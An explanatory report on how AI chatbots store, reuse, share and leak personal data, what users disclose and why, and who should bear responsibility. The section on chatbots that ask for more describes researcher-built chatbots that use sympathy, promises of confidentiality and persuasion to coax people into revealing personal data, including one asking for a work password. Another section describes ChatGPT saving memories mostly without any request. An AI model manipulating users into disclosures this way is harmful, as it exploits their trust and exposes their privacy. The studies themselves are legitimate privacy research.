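# Who should keep sensitive data out of AI chatbots: users who are warned or companies that are regulated

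## What happens to personal data typed into a chatbot

An AI chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language using a large language model, a system that learns to predict text from a very large quantity of it. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the most widely used, and its competitors include Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. People ask chatbots questions they once took to a search engine, and many they once took to a doctor, an accountant or a friend, along with details such as a diagnosis, a salary or a scan of a letter. The company that offers the chatbot, its *provider*, often keeps a record of all of this. People disagree about whether to keep the most dangerous details out of that record by warning users to type less or by requiring providers to store less.

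*Personal data* is any information relating to a person who has been or could be identified. It includes even a favourite football team if the fan's name is attached. An *identifier* is a piece of data that points to one person or opens an account, such as a Social Security, passport or card number. *Sensitive data* covers identifiers, credentials such as passwords, and facts that could do serious harm if exposed, such as those about health, money or sexuality.

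Doreen, an imaginary user in Ohio, gets a letter from the US tax authority that shows her name, address and Social Security number, which together are enough for an impostor to apply for credit in her name. She doesn't understand the second paragraph, so she uploads a scan to a chatbot and asks whether she owes anything. The upload is a *disclosure*, the act of typing, speaking or uploading data to a chatbot, whatever happens to the data afterwards. The chatbot doesn't need her Social Security number to answer the question, but she discloses it because it is on the page.

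### From the upload to the chat history

Doreen's browser sends the scan to the provider's servers. *Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) explains that software there joins her message to the provider's standing instructions and the earlier turns of the same chat, and the model computes its answer from all of it. The model processes the number along with everything else in the letter. Some services also forward messages to another company. OpenRouter, for example, resells access to many models through one interface and sends each message to whichever company runs the chosen model.

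Chatbot providers can do without *retention*, which means keeping the record of a conversation, including any personal data in it, after the answer has gone out. OpenAI offers some business customers an arrangement called Zero Data Retention, under which it never logs the messages or the answers, according to its *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025).

Doreen has an ordinary consumer account, which has a different *default* (the setting that applies when the user does nothing). Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026, version of 18 May), uploaded files are part of a user's content, and the company keeps conversations until the user deletes them. Her letter therefore stays in her chat history, where she or anyone who gets into her account can find it next year. If she had used a Temporary Chat, the conversation would not have appeared in her history and OpenAI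 would not have trained its models on it. The company would still have kept a copy on its servers for up to 30 days, or longer if it saw a safety or legal reason.

### Memory

*Memory* is a feature that extracts facts from conversations and uses them in later ones. With memory on, ChatGPT might save the fact that Doreen has a dispute with the tax office and use it months later, when she asks about a mortgage. Most messages don't create a saved memory, so a letter can be in the chat history without being in memory. OpenAI lists deleting a conversation and deleting a saved memory as separate actions, so Doreen could delete the chat and forget to delete the memory that came from it.

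In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often users ask ChatGPT to make memory entries. They studied 2,050 entries from 80 users who had obtained copies of their own data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, and donated them to research. They searched the user message that triggered each entry for phrases such as "remember", "note that", "save" and "add to memory". Only 84 messages (4%) contained one. ChatGPT made the other 96% of entries without a detectable request.

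Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, repeated the exercise on 7,051 entries from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Their list of trigger phrases covered English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, and they accepted near matches, at 80% similarity or more, to catch typing errors and odd spellings. They set that threshold after checking 200 messages by hand, because a looser one wrongly matched "do you remember the news?" as a command. They found no matching request for 95.36% of entries.

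The two figures are close even though the populations are very different, which is reassuring. But both research groups used essentially the same method, which detects particular phrases and can miss requests worded differently. A user who writes "from now on, call me Doc" plainly wants a lasting change but uses none of the words that Dash and colleagues list. A missing request also doesn't prove that the user was unaware, because ChatGPT sometimes displays a notice when it saves something, although Zaman and Hoque did not see the notice every time they tried this themselves. OpenAI's help pages also disclosed that ChatGPT might save useful details unasked, so the figures are not evidence of a broken promise on that point. They do show fairly well that users seldom start the saving process themselves.

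The finding also rests on data that Zaman and Hoque collected in February 2026. By September, OpenAI had made a "Memory Summary" the default in place of the list of separate entries. Users can switch back to the old design, but the data they export no longer seems to contain the entries, which makes it hard for outsiders to repeat the count.

Doreen's number might not end up in memory, since OpenAI told users that it trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unless they ask. But Dash and colleagues found that 28% of memory entries held personal data and 7% held what the GDPR calls special-category data, such as facts about health or religion. These figures are rough, because another AI model labelled the entries, and it agreed with human annotators 74% of the time on a sample. The 28% is better read as the share of entries containing something conspicuously personal, since nearly any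 fact in a named person's account is legally personal data. Direct identifiers seem to be rare. Zaman and Hoque's classifier put 68 of the 7,051 entries, about 1%, in a category for medical record numbers and similar identifiers.

### Human review and training

Providers also use conversations to improve their products. *Training on chats* means using conversations to adjust a model. A company can store a chat for years without training on it.

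Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all appear to train on users' chats by default, according to *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, a Stanford University study (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). The study covers 28 company documents: the main privacy policies as of May 2025, the subsidiary policies they linked to, and the help pages users could reach from the chat window. King, Klyman and colleagues coded the documents by hand, mostly against the principles of the California Consumer Privacy Act, and a second team member checked each person's coding.

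| Company | Trains on chats by default | Way to opt out | Keeps chats indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Not specified in its policies; a notice in the chatbot indicates yes | Not specified | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes, since September 2025 | Yes | No: five years, or 30 days for users who opt out of training |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No: 18 months by default |
| Meta | Yes | Not specified | Yes |
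| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last column makes the companies look slightly better than they are. King and colleagues add that all six appear to keep some chats indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks, so "no" applies only to ordinary conversations. They are also more critical of Google in their text than in their table, writing that neither Google nor Meta gives users a clear way to opt out of training. Business customers get better terms than Doreen does, because the companies typically leave their data out of training unless the customers opt in.

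All of this evidence comes from the companies' documents, and the researchers had no access to their systems. A policy that a company "may" train on uploads does not establish that it trained on Doreen's scan. Still, the documents differ in ways that would matter to her. Google and OpenAI reserve the right to train on files that users upload. Microsoft excludes the contents of uploaded files, and was the only one of the six companies to describe removing names, phone numbers and sensitive personal data from chats before training. If an identifier does get into training data, a model may memorise it and repeat it to someone else, as researchers have shown for personal data in general. King and colleagues point out that the effect of any single item is practically impossible to isolate. The risk to one number in one letter is probably small, but nobody can put a figure on it.

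People may also read the letter. Google and OpenAI both state that human reviewers look at some chats for training, and both tell users to leave out anything they would not want a reviewer to see. Google writes, "Please don't enter confidential information in your conversations". By default it keeps reviewed chats for three years, separated from the user's account. That does little to protect Doreen, whose name and address are on the scan. Contractors who read chats for Meta told Business Insider in 2025 that they routinely saw information that identified users, and the reporters identified at least one person from the material. Chats can still be reviewed when a user opts out of training, because OpenAI continues to monitor content for fraud and misuse.

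At least two of the six have changed their terms since May 2025. Anthropic had trained only on the chats of users who opted in, but announced in August 2025 that it would reverse that default, a change King and colleagues took into account. OpenAI rewrote its US policy more than once in 2026, largely to allow for advertising. Ordinary users are unlikely to keep up with these changes. Help Net Security's *LLM privacy policies keep getting longer, denser, and nearly impossible to decode* summarises a study of 74 versions of the policies of 11 providers. The average policy was about 3,346 words long, 53% longer than the average software policy in 2019, and required the reading skills of an advanced college student.

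### Trackers and shared links

Providers' policies also let them pass personal data to vendors such as hosting firms and payment processors, which work under contract. Less visibly, the web page around the chatbot can carry other companies' advertising and analytics scripts, the same ones that run on shopping sites.

Jazlan and colleagues tested whether 20 popular chatbots share users' information with third parties. On each, they opened a new account in Chrome, typed "pregnancy test near me", and recorded everything the page sent while the chatbot answered. They searched this traffic for the prompt, its keywords, the chat's address and title, and the test user's name and email, including encoded and scrambled forms of each. Seventeen of the 20 shared information with at least one third party. The exceptions were Gemini, Meta AI and Duck.ai, though Google and Meta run their own advertising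 businesses, and Gemini's traffic went to Google Analytics.

Fifteen chatbots sent third parties the web address or internal identifier of the conversation, which shows that a particular visitor is having a particular chat but not what it says. Claude and Mistral sent the user's name and email to Intercom, a customer-support tool, as soon as the chat page loaded. Fewer sites sent the text itself. Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn sent the prompt and parts of the answer, in readable form, to Microsoft Clarity, a session-replay service that records a page as the visitor sees it so that the site's owner can play the visit back. If Doreen had used one of those three and the chatbot's answer had repeated her Social Security number on the screen, Clarity could have received it. On most of the others, a tracker might have learned that she had a chat open and perhaps who she was.

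The experiment used one prompt and one session per site, in a browser without built-in tracking protection, and left out mobile apps. It shows what third parties received but not what they did with it. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) covered more sites (42), including chatbots for health, legal and educational questions. Of these, 21 leaked conversation titles to trackers and nine leaked users' exact words. A title alone can reveal a lot, since many chatbots write it from the user's first message.

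Seven of the 20 sites that Jazlan and colleagues tested offer a private mode, and in those modes no content or user identity reached a third party. The notices introducing these modes contain little about tracking, so users would hardly know to choose one to avoid it.

Advertising gives providers another reason to share data. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, according to PPC Land. The Keyword reports that since 30 April, under a revised policy, the company has passed cookie and device identifiers to marketing partners and turned on marketing cookies by default for free accounts. ConductAtlas, which tracks policy changes, lists a later version, effective 10 September, that allows sharing data with selected partners for behavioural advertising.

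Doreen can also publish the letter herself without meaning to. Chatbots let users create a link to a conversation, and she might send one to her brother. In 2025 some ChatGPT users discovered that conversations they had shared were turning up in Google results. OpenAI had let search engines index the shared pages, and it removed the feature after a public outcry. King and colleagues found that Amazon also opened chats shared from its Nova chatbot to search engines, with the user's name removed. That would not help someone whose name was in the attachment. According to Make Tech Easier, hundreds of thousands of conversations with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, also appeared in Google results. The links in these cases worked as the companies had built them, without any break-in, but the users had understood "share" differently.

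### Legal demands

A court can ask for anything a company keeps. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and by late May 2025 a federal court in New York had ordered OpenAI to preserve its users' conversations, including deleted ones. The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, as well as business customers who used the models through OpenAI's programming interface without a Zero Data Retention agreement. It excluded the Enterprise and Edu plans. If Doreen had deleted the chat containing her upload that June, it would have disappeared from her screen, but OpenAI would have kept it in separate storage under legal hold.

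OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025. The company said in an October update that it would keep storing a limited set of data from April to September 2025 because the newspaper still wanted it, and that only a small legal and security team could access it. This is OpenAI's own account, and the update also attacked the newspaper, but the dates and the scope of the order are specific enough to rely on.

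Besides asking that OpenAI keep chats, the newspaper asked it to hand them over, first 1.4 billion conversations and later 20 million. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), OpenAI drew the 20 million at random from the period between December 2022 and November 2024, so some were almost three years old at the height of the dispute. OpenAI proposed to search for the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' articles and produce only those. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI complied. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, it states that it first ran the chats through a process meant to remove or mask private information and that it limits what the newspaper's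 side can copy. In March 2026, Judge Wang ordered it to produce another 88 million logs of ChatGPT's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Anthropic has also agreed to produce five million of its users' conversations in a separate lawsuit.

### Leaks

Stored chats also get out by accident. The largest documented case of 2026 involved Chat & Ask AI, a mobile app from the company Codeway that claimed more than 50 million users. The app is a wrapper, which passes messages on to models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and keeps its own copy. A security researcher known as Harry found that Codeway had misconfigured its database, so almost anyone could register as an authorised user and read it. He told 404 Media, whose *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* broke the story on 29 January, that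 he had access to 300 million messages from more than 25 million people, with full chat histories and times. Some users had asked about suicide. Harry had alerted Codeway on 20 January, and Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users* reports that the company fixed the mistake within hours. He also tested 200 iPhone apps for the same mistake and found it in 103. If Doreen had uploaded her letter to an app like this, two companies would have received it, and she might have known the name of only one.

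In October 2026 researchers at the news site Cybernews found an open storage area belonging to 302.ai, a service that gives customers access to many AI models. It held 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026). Nobody has confirmed that anyone malicious accessed the files before the researchers did. Nor has anyone confirmed malicious use of a flaw in ChatGPT's website that the security firm Parameter Labs reported to OpenAI on 18 October. The flaw could have exposed all of a logged-in user's private chats to an attacker if the user opened a shared link. OpenAI fixed it on 26 October, and the firm had tested it only on its own test accounts, according to InternetUA's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026).

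Such cases show that outsiders could have read the data, but not whether any did. In the second half of 2026, HD Moore, a security researcher working with the firm Dragos, looked for actual theft by sending close to two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained a fake secret, such as a password or a cloud-computing key, that he used nowhere else. Since he controlled the systems that those secrets opened, he could tell from any attempt to use one which service had lost it. *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three providers had suffered breaches without knowing it. Attackers used some of the secrets even though Moore had marked the prompts for zero retention, according to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*, and OpenRouter has since dropped three providers from its service. This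 suggests that a zero-retention setting does not guarantee that a prompt stays private. The experiment tested only credentials, which an attacker can try at once and whose use Moore could detect. The theft of a Social Security number produces no such signal, and Doreen might hear of it only when a lender wrote to her about a loan.

### Deletion

When a user deletes a conversation, OpenAI promises to remove it from its systems within 30 days, but it may keep content for longer if the law requires it, for security, or after banning an account for breaking its rules. It may also keep content that it has already stripped of identifying details and separated from the account, which it does for users who allow training. Deleting a conversation does not remove what a model has already learned from it. The promise also binds only OpenAI, so a company whose tracker collected the conversation's title,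 or a stranger who copied a shared page, can keep what they have.

Doreen's letter could have ended up at almost any point along this path, and what to do about it depends on who is expected to act. Advocates of *user education* want warnings, campaigns and training to persuade people like her to disclose less. They think the person holding the letter is best placed to cover up the number, because she can do so before anyone else receives it.

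Advocates of *platform-side controls* want providers to limit what they collect, keep and reuse, either voluntarily or because the law requires it, whatever users type. They believe the duty belongs with the company that designs the service, sets its defaults and holds the records.

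## What people tell chatbots, and why

Doreen gave a chatbot her Social Security number because it was on the tax office letter she wanted explained. A warning would have helped her only if she had stopped to think about the number. How much warnings could help other users depends on what they type and why. At first, outsiders could do little more than guess at this, because the providers hold the conversations.

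### An early count

WildChat is a collection of a million conversations from people who received free access to OpenAI's models in return for permission to publish what they typed. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) ran 5,000 of the English conversations, no more than one per internet address, through a commercial Microsoft service that detects personal data such as names, addresses and account numbers. The service found such data in more than 70% of them, although WildChat's creators had already tried to remove it. GPT-4 labelled the same conversations by subject and identified sensitive topics, such as sexual preferences or drug use, in almost 15%.

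The 70% figure is easy to misread because most of the hits were names of people and organisations, which turned up most often in stories and role-play, where they may be fictional. The service also made mistakes with code. None of the strings it marked as international bank account numbers was one, though most were access keys for online services, which can do serious damage in the wrong hands.

The users were also unusual because they had agreed to publication, and some may have picked WildChat because OpenAI could not trace forbidden requests to their own accounts. The study found that the text people put into chatbots is full of names, but it could not measure how often ordinary users reveal something about themselves.

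### Donated histories

Better evidence came when researchers asked ChatGPT users to export and donate their chat histories. The donors had typed everything before they knew anyone would study it. A group at Rutgers University in the United States paid 1,252 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan for complete histories running up to February 2026. It recruited them through Clickworker, a site that pays people for small online tasks. The memory entries that Zaman and Hoque counted came from the same pool.

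In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) used Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, to check all 1,242,109 of the donors' messages for personal information. It flagged 428,865 (34.5%) and sorted them into 20 categories. The last column below multiplies each category's share of flagged messages by 34.5% to give its share of all messages.

| What the message disclosed | Share of flagged messages | Share of all messages |
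|---|---|---|
| Job and education | 25.1% | 8.7% |
| Lifestyle and habits | 18.7% | 6.5% |
| Mental state, personality or mood | 11.6% | 4.0% |
| Location and movements | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Wealth or salary | 5.9% | 2.0% |
| Family life and relationships | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Physical health or diagnosis | 3.9% | 1.3% |
| Personal identifiers | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| Account credentials | 1.9% | 0.6% |
| Mental health | 1.4% | 0.5% |
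| Ten other categories | 14.6% | 5.0% |

Identifiers and credentials make up a small part of the personal information people give chatbots. Most of the rest is *contextual disclosure*, meaning facts about someone's life that do not name anyone by themselves, such as a job, a symptom or a quarrel with a sister. Persuading every user to keep card numbers and passwords out of chatbots would leave nearly all messages containing personal information unchanged, and contextual facts can still embarrass people and, in combination, help to identify them.

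The median donor first disclosed something personal within the first 14% of their history, which is later than the overall rate of 34.5% would suggest. If a third of everyone's messages held something personal, scattered at random, the first would usually come within two or three messages. For a donor with 427 messages, the median in this pool, the 14% mark falls at about the 60th message. Disclosures must therefore cluster in certain conversations and certain people, so the overall rate describes few individuals well. It also gives extra weight to heavy users, since the mean number of messages per donor was more than twice the median. People did not become noticeably more guarded with experience, as the first half of a history held on average 52.2% of its flagged messages.

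The 34.5% is also rough because of how the model labelled the messages. The researchers told it to flag users who stated their own age, gender, family role, religion or background. Yet most of the flagged messages ended up in other categories, such as jobs and habits, so the model seems to have flagged far more than they asked for. When sorting the messages, it was told to assume that whatever a user asks about concerns that user, so a student writing an essay on bankruptcy law might count as someone in financial trouble. One author checked 100 outputs for each labelling task by hand. A fair reading is that about a third of messages touch on the user's life, if that is defined generously.

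The identifier figures are probably too low, because a script on each donor's own computer removed names, email addresses and similar details before the upload (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026, *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*). An unknown number of identifiers were therefore missing from what the model read.

The donors were also unrepresentative. They were younger, more technical and more fluent in English than their countries' populations, and all of them were willing to sell their chat history. They may have been less discreet than average, or they may have had less to hide, since people with embarrassing histories might have declined.

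*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial check from richer countries. It covers 825,000 exchanges from 300 users in the United States, Germany, Italy, France and Spain, who obtained their histories under the GDPR's right of access. Health was the most common topic, at 10.1%, followed by finance, at 9.4%. Personal disclosures became more common and more varied between December 2022 and January 2026, and by mid-2025 most participants were making them. The study included only committed users, with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. A language model, GPT-4o, again did the labelling.

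### Health

Zaman and Hoque also searched the Rutgers histories for health data alone. In 179,057 conversations from the 1,057 donors who had sent more than ten messages, Llama flagged personal health data in 21.31%. (Their breakdown by level of risk adds up to 21.1%.) Each flagged conversation got a single label. About 40% mentioned age, gender or occupation as background to a health question, and about a quarter concerned diet, exercise, sleep or supplements. Another 16% described symptoms. Users named a particular hospital, clinic or doctor in 8.6%, and in 8.1% they revealed a stigmatized condition, such as mental illness, HIV or drug use.

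Direct clinical identifiers, such as a medical record number or a full name tied to an illness, appeared in only 632 conversations, about one in 283. The true rate is almost certainly higher, by an unknown amount, because software replaced names, places and phone numbers with placeholders as soon as the archives arrived. A message that gave a full name and a diagnosis would usually have reached the model without the name.

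Two authors reviewed 200 of the model's labels and judged 94% of them correct, but they could see its answers, which makes agreement more likely than if they had labelled the same conversations blind. A bigger uncertainty is what counts as health data. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella grouped the donated conversations by topic, kept the groups about health, and found 15,555 health conversations among 202,590, or 7.7%. This is compatible with Zaman and Hoque's result, because they would count a cover letter that mentions a bad back and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella probably would not. Together with the 10.1% that Karnam and colleagues found, these results suggest that roughly one conversation in ten is about health, and that perhaps another one in ten mentions it in passing.

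Zaman and Hoque also told the model to assume that a symptom or drug was the user's own unless the user said otherwise. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that only 46% to 64% of health conversations, depending on the country, were about the user's own health. Some of the 21% must therefore concern other people, or nobody in particular.

### What users know when they disclose

Nobody forced the donors to type any of this, but that alone does not make their disclosures voluntary. A free and informed choice also requires that the person notice she is disclosing something and understand roughly where it will go. She needs a reasonable way to get help without doing so, and nobody should have manipulated her into disclosing it. The information should also be hers to share.

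Surveys suggest that many users know that chats are sensitive. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, questioned 300 Americans who used ChatGPT. They found that 82% rated conversations with chatbots as sensitive or highly sensitive, a higher share than for emails and social media posts but lower than for text messages and phone calls. Yet 47% had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT, so at least 29% had done so while rating such conversations as sensitive. In addition, 35% had discussed their finances and 27% their mental health. Asked whether their chats would stay private, on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100, respondents averaged 40.

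People may know there is a risk and judge the help to be worth it, in which case warnings would tell them little that is new. Or they may have given up on privacy because everything online seems to leak and one more leak hardly matters. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also covered the topics people discussed rather than what they disclosed. Someone who asks how much protein is in lentils has discussed health without revealing much. The sample had too many men, Democrats and graduates to represent the country.

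Tran and colleagues also showed each of these respondents 30 invented scenarios in which somebody received their ChatGPT conversations, and asked how appropriate this was. The average rating was 37.6 out of 100. Scenarios in which nobody had told the user about the data collection scored about four points lower than those in which the user had consented in advance, and leaving identifying details in the text lowered the score by another two points. Ratings did not differ detectably between hospitals, insurers and technology companies as recipients. The effects of consent and identifying details are small compared with the general dislike of sharing, but they suggest that people who type something to get an answer have not, by doing so, agreed to whatever a company later does with it.

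People can be uneasy about chatbots in general and still be wrong about how they handle data. *Beyond PII* (2025) reviews the earlier research, most of it small interview studies or surveys in one country. In one study, some users thought that ChatGPT worked like a search engine and did not know that a model can memorise its training data. In another, few participants used the available privacy controls, and many misunderstood what opting out of training or deleting data would do.

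Memory causes similar confusion. In interviews for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), one participant believed that memory "can only be maintained in the same dialogue window", and others agreed. Some users opened a new chat to make the model forget a bad instruction. But ChatGPT's memory carries facts between chats, so users who think each chat is separate have not consented to what happens. Interviews like these show that some people hold such beliefs, but not how common the beliefs are among hundreds of millions of users.

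Users may often not be thinking about privacy at all. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) gave ten computer science students a working imitation of ChatGPT and everyday tasks such as summarising a text, searching a long document and drafting emails. They had planted names, home addresses, birth dates and Social Security numbers in the material, and they did not mention that the study was about privacy. The students, who talked through their thinking as they worked, concentrated on the task and showed little concern for the data.

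In a second session, a panel pointed out sensitive items before the students sent each message, and they became more careful. Everyone got the panel second, so practice may explain part of the change. We can't tell from ten students handling invented data how often people share sensitive data in ordinary life, even though the researchers encouraged the students to treat the data as their own. But the students understood computers better than most people and still passed the data on without much thought. Someone who knows less and is worried about a tax bill is unlikely to do better.

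### Tasks that need the data

Sometimes a user who knows all this will disclose sensitive information anyway, because the chatbot can't answer the question without it. For example, it can't check whether two medicines are safe to take together unless the user names them.

To test how much personal context matters, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had Google's Gemini rate the safety of ChatGPT's answers in the donated health conversations, first on their own and then with what the same user had revealed in earlier chats. The added context raised the share of conversations rated high-risk by 13 to 17 percentage points. About one in four that had looked safe without it were rated unsafe for the person asking. Advice to fast, for example, may be harmless to a healthy adult but dangerous to someone with an ulcer.

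A user who withholds her medical history may therefore get an answer that suits somebody else. But telling ChatGPT more does not necessarily make its advice safer, since the users had already typed those facts at some point and ChatGPT still gave the risky answers. The ratings also come from a model, and no clinician confirmed that anyone came to harm.

The information a task requires is nearly always contextual. A chatbot's answer can depend on whether a patient takes blood thinners, but not on the patient's record number. Doreen could likewise have covered her Social Security number. Need therefore explains many disclosures of context but very few of identifiers.

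Many identifiers probably reach chatbots because they are part of a document the user shares. Mireshghallah and colleagues found identifying data in 48% of the WildChat conversations that involved translation, and in 16% of those that involved editing or debugging code. A user could take the names out of a contract, have it translated and put them back, but that would use up some of the time she hoped to save. Earlier interviews, which Hadi Nezhad and colleagues summarise, found that users weigh privacy against usefulness and the effort of protecting themselves. Some choose to clean their text by hand, some to avoid the task and some to accept the risk, which is easy to do by default.

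Without a chatbot, some people would get no help at all. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026) lists reasons from earlier research for taking mental health problems to a chatbot, including cost, distance, stigma and a shortage of therapists. It also cites research showing that users may wrongly assume the law protects these conversations as it protects those with a therapist. Wang and colleagues generated their 240 conversations by computer, so their study doesn't measure how many real users believe this.

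Zaman and Hoque offer a similar explanation for differences between countries. In Brazil, 5.5% of conversations carried a high or extreme privacy risk, against 3.2% to 3.4% in the other three countries, and they point to long waits in the public health system. That is plausible, but they did not measure anyone's access to a doctor. They also suggest that Pakistanis disclose less because families there keep health matters to themselves, but that fits their numbers badly, since Pakistan's 3.2% is the same as India's. If lack of care does drive disclosure, people who can't afford a doctor are the least free to withhold health facts, and a warning doesn't change that.

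### Facts about other people

Users also disclose information about other people. In the Rutgers histories, 11% of Nigerian women's health conversations concerned a dependant, compared with 1% of men's. The figures were 9% and 4% in Pakistan, 6% and 1% in Brazil, and 3% for both in India. The women who had these conversations were mostly between 26 and 35, which suggests that many were asking about their children.

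A mother who describes her son's rash to a chatbot is probably making a sensible decision for him. Other cases are harder to defend. Mireshghallah and colleagues found whole emails and private messages in WildChat, most of them about work or money. In one conversation, a teacher who wanted help with a recommendation letter gave details of a student's courses and a mark. The student did not choose to share them, and a warning that appeals to the teacher's own safety gives the teacher little reason to withhold them.

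Counts exist only for the health conversations. No one knows how often people disclose facts about colleagues, clients and former partners, partly because the Rutgers researchers removed other people's names along with the donors' own.

### Chatbots that ask for more

Chatbots can also ask questions, and the way they ask changes how much people tell them.

Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, ran a randomised experiment with 502 people, most of them from Britain, the rest of Europe and the United States. Each participant talked to one of four kinds of chatbot. The first was an ordinary assistant, the second openly asked for personal information, the third gave useful answers before asking, and the fourth asked while responding with sympathy and promising confidentiality. Each kind ran on three open models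 so that the results would not depend on one of them. Participants believed the study was about their general experience of chatbots, and the researchers told them its real purpose afterwards.

An extraction program then counted the items of personal data in each conversation. People told the ordinary assistant almost nothing personal. They told all three of the others significantly more, and told the two less subtle chatbots the most. More than 90% of the people who talked to a chatbot built to extract data disclosed something, compared with 24% of those who instead saw an optional form offering a more personalised chat in return for the same kind of data. More than 80% of the chatbots' users answered every request for data, compared with 6% of those who saw the form. The most common disclosures were fairly mild (age, hobbies, country), and health conditions and income came up less often.

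The sympathetic chatbot is the most worrying, although it obtained less information than the two blunter versions. Its users thought it the least risky of the three and trusted it as much as the ordinary assistant. They were also no more likely than the ordinary assistant's users to say they had given false answers. Zhan and colleagues checked some of these reports against the details participants had registered with the recruitment site, and identified 40 people who had definitely lied to their chatbot. Of these, 33 had talked to one of the blunter versions, four to the sympathetic one and three to the ordinary one. People evidently can protect themselves when they notice that someone is collecting data. Sympathy seems to make them less likely to notice, so it is hard to call the resulting disclosure a free choice.

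*Power of Words* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) found similar results among 84 participants who chatted in Chinese about study, work and daily life. Chatbots that used persuasive techniques drew out some personal data in 97.3% of dialogues, compared with 54.8% for a version without them. They obtained the specific item they targeted in 61.7% of dialogues, compared with 20.2%. Elsewhere the paper gives that 20.2% figure as 32.7%, which would make the effect much smaller, though still large. Users trusted the most effective version no less than the plain one and were no less satisfied with it. The study did not check whether the disclosures were true, although participants said afterwards that they had given genuine details.

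Both experiments tested chatbots that researchers had built to extract data, on university websites, where people may feel safer than they would elsewhere. They provide little evidence about how ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini behave. But commercial chatbots have become more forward. Karnam and colleagues found that the share of conversations in which the user took up at least one of ChatGPT's own suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50% during the period they studied. ChatGPT also came to present itself in human terms about twice as often. Users disclosed more about themselves over the same years, but they were also using ChatGPT for more purposes, and more private ones. The chat histories therefore can't show that ChatGPT's manner caused the increase in disclosure, and they contain no evidence that OpenAI designed it to do so.

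One participant in the Chinese experiment refused to give a chatbot a work password because sharing it was against company policy. The chatbot had offered to connect to an internal system at the participant's workplace and asked for the login details. This is only one case, and the offer itself does not seem to have made the participant suspicious.

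## What it means to bear the burden

The participant who kept a work password from the chatbot was taking a precaution. If the password had leaked, someone would have had to bear the loss, and someone might have had to prove where the leak began. People who argue over whether users or companies should "bear the burden" of protecting sensitive data often treat these three burdens as one, although each can fall on a different party.

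Suppose that Doreen's Social Security number sits in her chat history until an intruder copies the provider's logs. A year later a lender writes to her about a $5,000 loan she never took out. Doreen could have covered the number, and the provider could have masked it when it arrived. The lender may have to write off the loan, and Doreen spends her evenings on the phone clearing her name, but the provider loses nothing unless a law or a court makes it pay. If Doreen sues, she will normally have to prove that the thief got the number from the chatbot and not from her bank, her employer or her recycling bin. The provider holds the best evidence, a record of who got into the logs.

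A legislature could assign these burdens in almost any combination. It could order providers to filter out identifiers but make users bear the remaining losses, or expect users to be careful but still make providers pay for losses. So even someone who is sure that Doreen should have covered her number still has to decide who should pay for the loan.

### Tests for assigning a burden

The best-known test comes from the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), he argued that accident law should reduce the sum of the harm from accidents and the expense of avoiding them. Responsibility should therefore go to the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest total cost. Economists write the sum as x + p(x)h, where x is spending on precautions, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and h is the harm from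 an accident. Another dollar of precaution is worth spending only if it reduces expected harm by more than a dollar. The philosopher Jules Coleman explains in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents* (2005) that some accidents are therefore not worth preventing.

The American judge Richard Posner (2005), in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents*, accepts the cheapest-avoider test as a useful simplification but complains that Calabresi condemned existing negligence law without studying how it worked in practice. The same complaint applies to anyone who names the cheapest avoider of chatbot leaks without measuring what precautions cost.

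What each party knows also matters. Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, proposed putting the loss on whichever party is better placed to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on that comparison. Doreen knows that her number is on the page, but only the provider knows how long it keeps uploads, who can read them and how well it guards them.

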